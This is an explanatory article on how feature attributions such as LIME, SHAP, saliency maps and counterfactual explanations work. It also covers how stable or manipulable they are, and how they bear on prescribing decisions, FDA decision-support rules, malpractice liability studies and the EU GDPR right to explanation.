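# Relying on AI explanations in medicine and law when the explanations can be unstable or manipulated

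## What a feature attribution says about a prediction

A feature attribution gives each input to a predictive model a score for how much it pushed a particular prediction up or down. In medicine and law, readers usually see it as a short list of "top reasons" beside a risk score or recommendation. Developers supply these lists because many accurate models, including large collections of decision trees and deep neural networks, are too complicated for a person to read. Such a list is a post hoc explanation, meaning that software computes it after the fact. Clinicians may cite it to justify a prescription, and parties to a dispute may cite it to attack or defend a decision. However, the same prediction can come with very different lists, either because the explanation is unstable or because someone has manipulated it.

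Here are two invented examples. An 80-year-old woman on a hospital ward gets a score of 16 from a model that predicts deterioration. The screen lists her lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) and her age as the top two reasons. A 23-year-old man awaiting a bail hearing gets 8 out of 10 from a model that predicts rearrest. The top reasons given for his score are his four earlier arrests, his age and his lack of a steady job.

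Her list means that a particular calculation, applied to this model, credits more of her score to her lactate than to her age, and the meaning of "credits" depends on the calculation. This is much less than a diagnosis, and his list is likewise much less than an account of his character.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's answers on altered copies of one case. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the software only has to be able to run the model, whatever is inside it. For the ward patient the steps are these:

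1. Make many altered copies of her record, for example by adding random noise to her values. (For a text, the software deletes words. For a photograph, it greys out patches.)
2. Run the model on every copy and note the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width that somebody has to choose.
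4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, keeping only a handful of inputs. Its coefficients are the attribution.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. This is meant to let a doctor use their knowledge of flu to judge whether to trust the model.

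Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a limit of the method. Even among patients very similar to the one in question, the model's output may curve too sharply for any straight-line formula to describe it well. They pointed out that the software can measure how well the formula fits and show that figure to the user, but a list of top reasons alone leaves it out.

### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP is a family of methods that divide a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a group's joint winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction over the reference data, the cases the method compares hers with.

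The calculation starts from that average. It then puts the patient's actual values in, one input at a time, and records how far the model's output moves at each step. The movement can depend on the order, so the calculation averages over all possible orders. As a formula, the attribution to input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

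where *N* is the set of all *d* inputs and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* keep the patient's values and the others take values from the reference data. The square bracket is therefore the movement that comes from adding input *i* to the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

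Attributions computed this way always add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The attributions add up to the prediction for this patient minus the average prediction over the reference data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, gives an example in which the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%. SHAP might divide the 5-point difference into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications.

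The primer notes that people often consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. Much of that standing comes from Lundberg and Lee's proof that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy two further conditions: an absent input gets zero, and an input whose contribution grows never gets a smaller share. The theorem settles how to divide the gap once somebody has fixed *v*, which includes the reference data and the way of filling in absent inputs. It leaves the choice of *v* open, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, says this choice is often the most consequential one in the whole procedure.

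Computing exact attributions for a model with *d* inputs requires evaluating 2^*d* groups of inputs, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible in general beyond about 20 inputs. Software for tree-based models can still compute exact values by using the models' structure. For other models, software usually evaluates a sample of the groups and estimates the rest, so the attributions it reports are often approximations.

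### A score with two inputs

Suppose the ward's model is simple enough to check by hand:

risk score = 2 × lactate + 0.1 × age

The patient has a lactate of 4 millimoles per litre and is 80 years old, so her score is 8 + 8 = 16. The reference data are the other patients on the ward, whose average lactate is 1.5 and average age is 60. Their average score is 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves a difference of 7 points to divide between lactate and age. For a linear formula, the Shapley calculation simplifies to a rule, stated by Lundberg and Lee, that multiplies each weight by the patient's value minus the reference average.

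| Input | Patient | Ward average | Difference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Age | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | | | 7.0 |

Lactate ranks first even though the two inputs each contribute 8 points in the formula. Its lead comes entirely from the comparison with this ward, and other reference data can reverse the ranking.

In this model the order of the steps makes no difference. Lactate adds 5 points whether it goes in first, moving the score from 9 to 14, or after age, moving it from 11 to 16. In real models the order usually matters. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 4 points for anyone whose lactate is above 2 and whose age is above 70, and for simplicity that every reference patient sits exactly at the ward averages. The patient's score is now 20 and the gap is 11. Lactate adds 5 points if it goes in first, and 9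 if it goes in after age, because it then triggers the bonus. The average is 7. By the same reasoning age gets 4, and the two add up to the gap of 11.

If her lactate returns to the ward average and her age stays the same, the score drops from 20 to 11, a fall of 9, although the attribution to lactate was 7. Both figures are correct. They differ because the Shapley rule splits the bonus between the two inputs that jointly produce it, so the attribution to one input no longer equals the effect of changing it. The two figures are sure to match only when the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on a single input.

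### Saliency maps

For an X-ray or a photograph the inputs are pixels, so a list of top reasons would be useless. A saliency map instead shows the feature attribution as a heat map over the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described the basic gradient version. In a linear model, the size of each pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image. The weights of that function are the gradient, the rate at which the score for a class such as "pneumonia" would change as each pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates, and the map shows the largest absolute rate across the colour channels at each pixel.

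Because the map shows absolute values, brightening the pixels in a bright patch could either raise or lower the score. The values also do not add up to the prediction. They measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which can differ greatly from overall importance. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by about 0.993, and x accounts for the entire rise. But the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so a gradient method would assign x very little importance there.

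Raw gradient maps also tend to be speckled. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network. Each channel in that layer is a coarse map of some visual pattern. The software averages the gradient over each channel to get its weight, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive part. It then stretches the resulting smooth blob to the size of the image, so the blob's edges are much less precise than they look on top of a sharp X-ray.

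### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change, and it gives no scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a loan applicant learns that they would have been offered a loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

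If the ward's alarm goes off at a score of 12 or more (using the original formula, without the bonus), there are two simple counterfactuals for the patient. The alarm would have stayed silent if either her lactate had been below 2 or she had been under 40. Both are true, but a doctor could hope to change only her lactate. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this and thought that several varied counterfactuals would often be more informative than a single "closest" one. Their definition holds all other inputs constant and requires no knowledge of how the world works, which makes counterfactuals easy to produce but limits what they mean.

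### What does not follow from the list

These calculations do not show that an input caused the illness or the crime. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a model, reported in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk of complications. The pattern in the data was real because these patients typically received aggressive care, which the model could not account for. A correct attribution for that model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor who read this as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that asthma protects against complications.

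*cc-Shapley* (2026) constructs a similar example in which Shapley values make a carbohydrate-rich breakfast look protective against diabetes. The more likely explanation is what statisticians call suppression, where an input is useful to a model because it corrects for something in another input. For example, knowing that someone ate a heavy breakfast might correct a blood sugar reading. Likewise, "no steady job" near the top of the defendant's list means that the model's output is higher for people without one, but it isn't evidence that unemployment would lead him to offend.

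An attribution does not show that the prediction is right. The Shapley formula uses the model, the patient's record and the reference data, but not what later happened to the patient, and the attributions add up equally well for good and bad predictions. An attribution can still help a knowledgeable reader notice that something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. This ability to expose faults is probably the best argument for using attributions. But people recognized this fault because they knew the subject. When nobody knows what the sensible reasons for a prediction would be, an attribution is much less likely to help them notice a fault.

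A feature attribution does not show that changing the input would change the outcome, though that is the most tempting way to misread it. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers contain statements of the form "increasing this input by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution". The bonus example above shows why this is wrong even for the model's own prediction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor using a model for heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor looks at a plot of other patients, sees that the values for age climb towards zero by 53, and infers that the same patient would get a higher risk if older. The paper gives a counterexample in which the plot appears to rise with age while the model's prediction for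 the patient falls. This can happen because changing age also changes the attributions to other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age leaves those out.

An explanation of a model's prediction does not show how changing a feature would affect the patient. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a test in which clinicians read counterfactual statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". Such a statement can show only that the model would return a lower number for a record with lower cholesterol, although it is worded like treatment advice. Clinical trials are needed to tell whether lowering cholesterol helps this patient. Similarly, a treatment that cleared lactate from the ward patient's blood without treating her infection would lower her score but not make her better.

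### Faithful, stable and plausible

A reader who avoids these mistakes still needs to know whether the explanation is good, and "good" covers three properties that people often confuse.

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model's output depends on. A stable explanation stays much the same under small or arbitrary changes that don't alter the prediction, such as rounding a blood test result differently or rerunning the software. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

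A program that prints "lactate, age" for every patient without consulting the model would be perfectly stable, and most doctors would find its output plausible, but that output would not be faithful to the model. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific artefacts in chest X-rays instead of the disease. A faithful saliency map for this detector would highlight the artefacts and look absurd to a radiologist, but it would be far more useful than a plausible map that was unfaithful.

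Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether the explanation matched the model would not have needed it. In the test with the cholesterol statements, ten clinicians rated SHAP summary plots 4.5 out of 5, the counterfactual statements 4.2 and LIME 3.1. By Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, these scores measure plausibility and presentation, not whether any of the explanations was true of the model.

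An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe the model.

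They add that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. It is more practical to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, perhaps only for certain kinds of cases.

Stability is easier to define. Günther and colleagues call SHAP values locally stable if, for every case in a chosen neighbourhood of the patient, each attribution stays within a set tolerance of the patient's own. Their example fails this test badly, because among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, people of almost the same age have attributions for age with opposite signs. Since SHAP values add up to the prediction, they can only be stable where the model is stable too, so some instability accurately reflects an erratic model. But when the prediction barely changes and the order of the reasons changes a lot, a reader who sees only one version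 has little reason to rely on that order.

### Unstable and manipulated explanations

An explanation can be unstable even when nobody has manipulated it. LIME makes its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies that sampling as a source of uncertainty in its explanations. Two runs on the same patient may therefore produce different top reasons.

An explanation is manipulated when somebody shapes it to mislead, through the input, the model, the method or the wording. Often the manipulator is the explanation provider, the party that computes and supplies the explanation. The provider is usually the model's maker or user. An outsider can also manipulate an explanation by altering an image before the model receives it.

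Unstable and manipulated explanations differ in how they came about, so the list of features alone may not show which kind it is. Instability also makes manipulation easier. A provider who runs LIME twenty times and hands over the most convenient result has misled the recipient, even though the software produced every number. But a manipulated explanation can also be stable. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) designed models to decide by race and still receive innocent-looking explanations. Repeating the calculation is a sensible way to catch an unstable explanation, but it offers little protection against such a model.

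## Where prescribing and treatment decisions rest on explanations

Suppose a doctor is treating a patient for typhoid fever, and the hospital's software recommends the antibiotic azithromycin, listing the patient's platelet count and age as the top two reasons. The doctor and the hospital need to decide what to use this list for before they ask whether it is faithful to how the software made its recommendation, because the list may be good enough for one purpose and worthless for another.

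The most obvious use of an explanation is to help the doctor choose a drug. The doctor needs to know whether this patient is likely to do better on azithromycin than on the alternatives, and even a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind the software's recommendation isn't enough to establish that. The doctor may also use the explanation to record a reason in the notes. Writing "The software recommended azithromycin and listed platelet count and age" accurately records what was on the screen, but a doctor who writes "I chose azithromycin because of the platelet count" is making a medical claim and should be able to support it without the software.

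A doctor may want grounds for overriding the software. A faithful list of the factors behind its recommendation can help, for example by showing that the model relied heavily on a platelet count that somebody typed in wrongly. If the patient is harmed, the doctor may have to defend the choice a year later, and the list then matters as part of what the doctor knew at the time. The hospital has to save the list as it appeared on the day, because rerunning the software may produce a different one.

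### The US rule on reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, an explanation can also help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software's intended purpose has to meet all four of these criteria (in shortened form):

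1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

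Because of the first criterion, software that analyses X-rays is a device whatever saliency map comes with it. Explanations matter most under Criterion 4.

The agency set out its reading of the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. The guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy Criterion 4 in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

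- the intended use, including the intended users and patients
- the inputs that the software needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain-language description of how the makers developed and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

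The agency adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline.

One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails Criterion 4 partly because the clinician cannot find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". It also fails to disclose its inputs adequately and gives too little detail about its development and validation data. A maker could easily respond to the first problem by adding a SHAP list, but that would not fix the other two.

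The other example, software that ranks depression treatments using outcomes from a database of clinical studies, is closer to prescribing. It shows the doctor which parts of the patient's record it used, but it still fails because the doctor cannot get the full study reports and the software does not identify the studies that best match the patient, or considerations such as the drugs' warnings. A similar tool for chemotherapy passes because it provides all of this information. So for a drug recommendation, the FDA's "basis" is largely evidence that a doctor can look up and read. A feature attribution is harder to review because the doctor has nothing outside the software to compare it with.

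The FDA asks for results from studies that validated the recommendations, and it says that some makers may need usability testing. Neither measures whether the displayed basis is faithful to the model, and the FDA doesn't ask for any other evidence that it is. A hospital shouldn't treat the exemption as a sign that anyone has checked the displayed basis against the model.

#### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

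The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which it says gets worse when people have to act urgently. The 2022 guidance put this limit on urgent decisions under Criterion 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that moving the limit to Criterion 4 leaves the overall approach the same, and that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as "time critical".

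The FDA lists software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sets off an alarm. The deterioration alarm for the 80-year-old ward patient would almost certainly be a device too, even if the screen explained her score well.

Software that names a single treatment instead of offering a list normally fails Criterion 3, because the FDA regards it as giving a directive. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of FDA slides from March, classes this tool as meeting every criterion except the third. If the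 tool also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail Criterion 1 and remain under FDA oversight.

The antibiotic tool still has to satisfy Criterion 4, so the doctor must be able to review why it recommends this drug. Several antibiotics are often reasonable, so a hospital should ask how the maker established that only one was appropriate.

### Prescribing tools and the reasons they show

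Attributions are still unusual in software for choosing antidepressants. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), a systematic review, found only two studies that used formal explanation methods. In one, Benrimoh and colleagues used a gradient-based saliency method to identify the five features that contributed most to each prediction, and gave these to clinicians.

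Benrimoh's group also developed Aifred, which shows doctors a patient's predicted probability of remission on 10 common antidepressants and on combinations of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (2025) reports a randomized trial of the tool. Aifred also guides doctors through treatment guidelines and tracks patients' symptoms, so a trial of the whole tool cannot isolate the effect of any explanation.

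A more basic limitation is that a list of features behind a predicted chance of remission explains the prediction for one drug, while the doctor has to choose between several. *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever* (2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts how each patient would do on each candidate drug. The researchers grouped patients by the drug the model recommended and computed SHAP values for each group. Platelet count and age were the most influential inputs in every group, whether the model had recommended azithromycin, ceftriaxone or amoxicillin. The researchers concluded that the patient's physiological state largely drove the recommendations.

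Inputs that matter this much for every drug may say more about how ill the patient is than about which drug to give. Here are some invented numbers for the patient at the start of this section:

| | Azithromycin | Ceftriaxone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of recovery | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Platelet count | +12 | +12 | 0 |
| Age | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Potassium | +2 | −3 | +5 |
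| This patient's predicted chance | 80% | 75% | +5 |

The screen shows the top two reasons for azithromycin, platelet count and age. Both are correct, but neither explains why the model prefers azithromycin. The entire 5-point advantage comes from potassium, which ranks last for both drugs. With Shapley values, subtracting one drug's column from the other's gives a valid attribution for the difference, provided both columns use the same reference data. A hospital that wants reasons for a choice between drugs should therefore ask for the last column. That column explains the model's preference, but the model may be wrong about potassium.

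A counterfactual explanation can avoid this problem by showing what would have had to differ for the model to select another drug. *Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)* (Qin, Chignell and colleagues, 2025) applies counterfactual reasoning to the choice of depression medication.

Some explanations are faithful by construction but cover only the last step of the calculation. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians chose antidepressants for three fictional patients. One version of the study's prototype combined the chance of remission and the risks of three side effects into a single score for each drug, using weights that the physician set with sliders. Stacked bars showed how much each outcome contributed to the score.

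One of the patients, "Emma", was very concerned about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. Sertraline gave her the highest chance of remission, 46%, with a 25% risk of sexual dysfunction. Bupropion gave her a 39% chance of remission, with a 5% risk of sexual dysfunction. The bars correctly show how a physician's weights turn such figures into a ranking, but they do not explain why Emma's chance of remission on sertraline is 46%.

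Physicians rated the version with sliders the most useful, and changed their initial choice in 33.3% of cases when using it. They changed it in 26.3% of cases with the probabilities alone, and in 15.8% with weights that a panel of psychiatrists had fixed in advance. The study can't show whether these changes were improvements, because the researchers constructed the probabilities from the literature and expert opinion.

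#### Doses

Researchers often present attributions as evidence that a dosing model is sensible. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a model that recommends hourly insulin doses. SHAP ranked recent and past glucose measurements and signs of severe illness, such as mechanical ventilation, among the most important inputs. The researchers wrote that this ranking fits clinical intuition and suggests that the model uses clinically relevant information.

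That argument rests on plausibility, and their comparison with human experts is much better evidence. Two senior endocrinologists, who could see each patient's full record, worked out doses for 10 patients from the main dataset. GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by 0.9 units on average, while the treating doctors' doses differed by 1.97. For 10 patients from another database, GLUCOSE was again closer, but by a smaller margin (1.90 units, against 2.24 for the treating doctors).

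The SHAP ranking is least useful when the model and clinicians disagree sharply, which is when a doctor would most want help. In the cases of greatest disagreement in the main dataset, clinicians had given an average of 5.9 units of insulin and the model recommended 1.8. The ranking shows that glucose strongly influences the model's recommendations, but not which dose was right.

*Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (2025), a review of dosing models for the blood thinner, makes a good case for explaining dose recommendations. If software suggests an unusual dose, the doctor needs to know whether the patient's genes, kidney function or other drugs led to it. The review goes too far, though, in describing SHAP and LIME as tools that turn unclear predictions into transparent recommendations. A large attribution to kidney function can prompt the doctor to recheck the kidney test, but it can't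 confirm that the dose is right.

Clinicians often ask for something other than a list of influential inputs. In the interview study *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), 9 of 20 clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if the software explained its rationale. One of them, discussing antidepressants for a fictional patient, wanted the software to weigh her risk of bleeding on aspirin and sertraline against the cardiovascular risks of weight gain or higher blood pressure. A list of inputs does not include this comparison.

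### When the doctor and the software disagree

A doctor who doubts an explanation may override the recommendation, and many doctors worry about the legal consequences. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked, "How do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios on experiments relevant to this question. The main figures come from a study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They asked members of the public to act as jurors in a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was a brain bleed in the case that 652 people read and lung cancer in the case that 682 people read.

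The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each:

| What the jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
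| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI than for working without one. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not clearly protect the radiologist. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms removed that difference in the brain bleed case, but in the cancer case the share siding with the patient fell by less than 6 points. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes.

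All of these jurors judged a case in which the radiologist had been wrong and the patient had been harmed, so the results do not measure the overall legal risk of overriding AI. A doctor who correctly rejects bad advice will usually not be sued. The study also did not examine explanations, and jurors might react differently if the doctor could show that the AI had given an absurd reason for its advice.

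The doctor's response after the disagreement seems to matter too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study from March 2026, in which 282 people judged the brain bleed case. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. For a prescriber, the nearest equivalent would be to write down a choice before looking at the software's recommendation and then reconsider it, but the study did not test this.

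#### A chemotherapy dose

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, come closer to prescribing. They repeated and extended an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. A fictional doctor gives a patient with ovarian cancer either the standard chemotherapy dose or a nonstandard one, after the hospital's AI has recommended one of the two. The patient is always harmed by the treatment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings from 1,202 US adults, arranged by the dose that the doctor gave:

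| | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose it recommended, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose and gave a nonstandard one were therefore rated lowest. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, following and rejecting its advice earned similar ratings, because doctors who followed it had the AI's support and those who rejected it gave the standard dose.

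Tacconelli and colleagues call those last two ratings statistically equivalent, which in their test means the gap is smaller than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points here. A modest difference could still exist. They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but also gave their lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice.

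A doctor who distrusts an explanation should therefore judge the recommendation separately. The recommended dose may still be the one in every guideline, even if the reasons given for it are bad, and rejecting it needs a medical argument about the patient. When the software recommends something unusual and its reasons make no sense, giving standard care appears to carry little or no extra legal risk. Both conclusions are tentative because they rest on the responses of online volunteers who read short fictional cases.

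Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

### Whether medicine needs explanations at all

Some researchers think hospitals should ask for evidence that a model is safe rather than for explanations of its outputs. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi et al., 2021) argues that current methods cannot reliably justify decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to establish whether a model is safe. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic et al., 2021) warns that a post hoc explanation can leave doctors feeling that they understand a model when they don't,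 and recommends that regulators focus on whether the software is safe and effective.

A randomized trial of PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool that helps personalize the choice of antidepressant, provides the kind of evidence the critics prefer. It measured what happened to patients, which an attribution cannot do. By 8 weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% under usual care, according to ReachMD's *Decision Support Tool Personalizes Antidepressant Treatment in MDD* (2026). The trial was not double-blind and a lot of data was missing, which weakens the result.

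Defenders reply that a validation study cannot fulfill all of a doctor's duties. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) presents the arguments that a doctor who acts on a prediction while "in the dark about the underlying factors" may fail in due diligence, and that doctors must be able to justify their judgments. The paper also quotes the opposing view that accuracy is necessary and sufficient for using AI responsibly.

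The defenders' best argument is that an explanation might help a doctor spot individual errors. If a validation study finds that a tool's recommendations are right for 90% of patients, the doctor still doesn't know whether the patient in the room is one of the other 10%. An explanation can help with this only if it is faithful and if wrong recommendations come with reasons that look wrong, and neither is safe to assume. In the typhoid example, platelet count and age would top the list of reasons for good and bad recommendations alike. Displaying the input values would let the doctor catch a mistyped platelet count without any attribution.

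Informed consent is another common argument for explanations. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that patients can give informed consent only if they and their doctors know the relevant factors in a decision. This is true, but the factors that matter to a patient are mainly the benefits and risks of each treatment, which a doctor can discuss using trial results but not a SHAP list.

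*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) acknowledges that in an experiment on prescribing, AI with explanations influenced doctors no more than AI without them. The paper still argues that evidence-based medicine needs explainability, because otherwise nobody could check whether a recommendation rests on a correct reading of the guidelines and literature. This argument strongly supports software that cites the guideline it applied, as in the FDA's examples, but gives much less support to feature attributions, which do not refer to any guideline or study.

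*Who moved my scan?* (2025) suggests that clinicians who now care more about accuracy than about explanations could change their minds as liability law develops. So far, though, mock-jury experiments give them a better reason to ask for error rates than for explanations.

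## Where legal disputes rest on explanations

Suppose a lender's software turns down an application for a car loan and lists the applicant's short credit history and high card balances as the top two reasons. The lender may have to give her a reason and may send her this list. Either side may use the list as evidence about whether the lender discriminated. If the dispute goes to trial, one of them may present the list to a jury as though it were expert testimony.

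A doctor and a hospital usually both want the patient to recover, but the lender and the applicant want different outcomes. This is an adversarial context, meaning that the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. The lender has a motive to choose the explanation that suits it best, so the applicant needs to know whether the law requires the explanation to be true, who can test it, and what happens if it is false.

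### The right to an explanation under EU privacy law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan can. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Article 15(1)(h) then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

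The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost only 10 euros a month, and *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good. She later went to court to enforce a ruling that the agency owed her information. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, explains that the court enforcing the ruling did not know what the agency had to do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

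In a passage quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the Court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her see which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either.

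The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Anyone with access to the model can check this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, by changing the data and running the model again. A SHAP value can't replace it, because a SHAP value can differ from the effect of changing an input, as it did for lactate in the ward example with the bonus.

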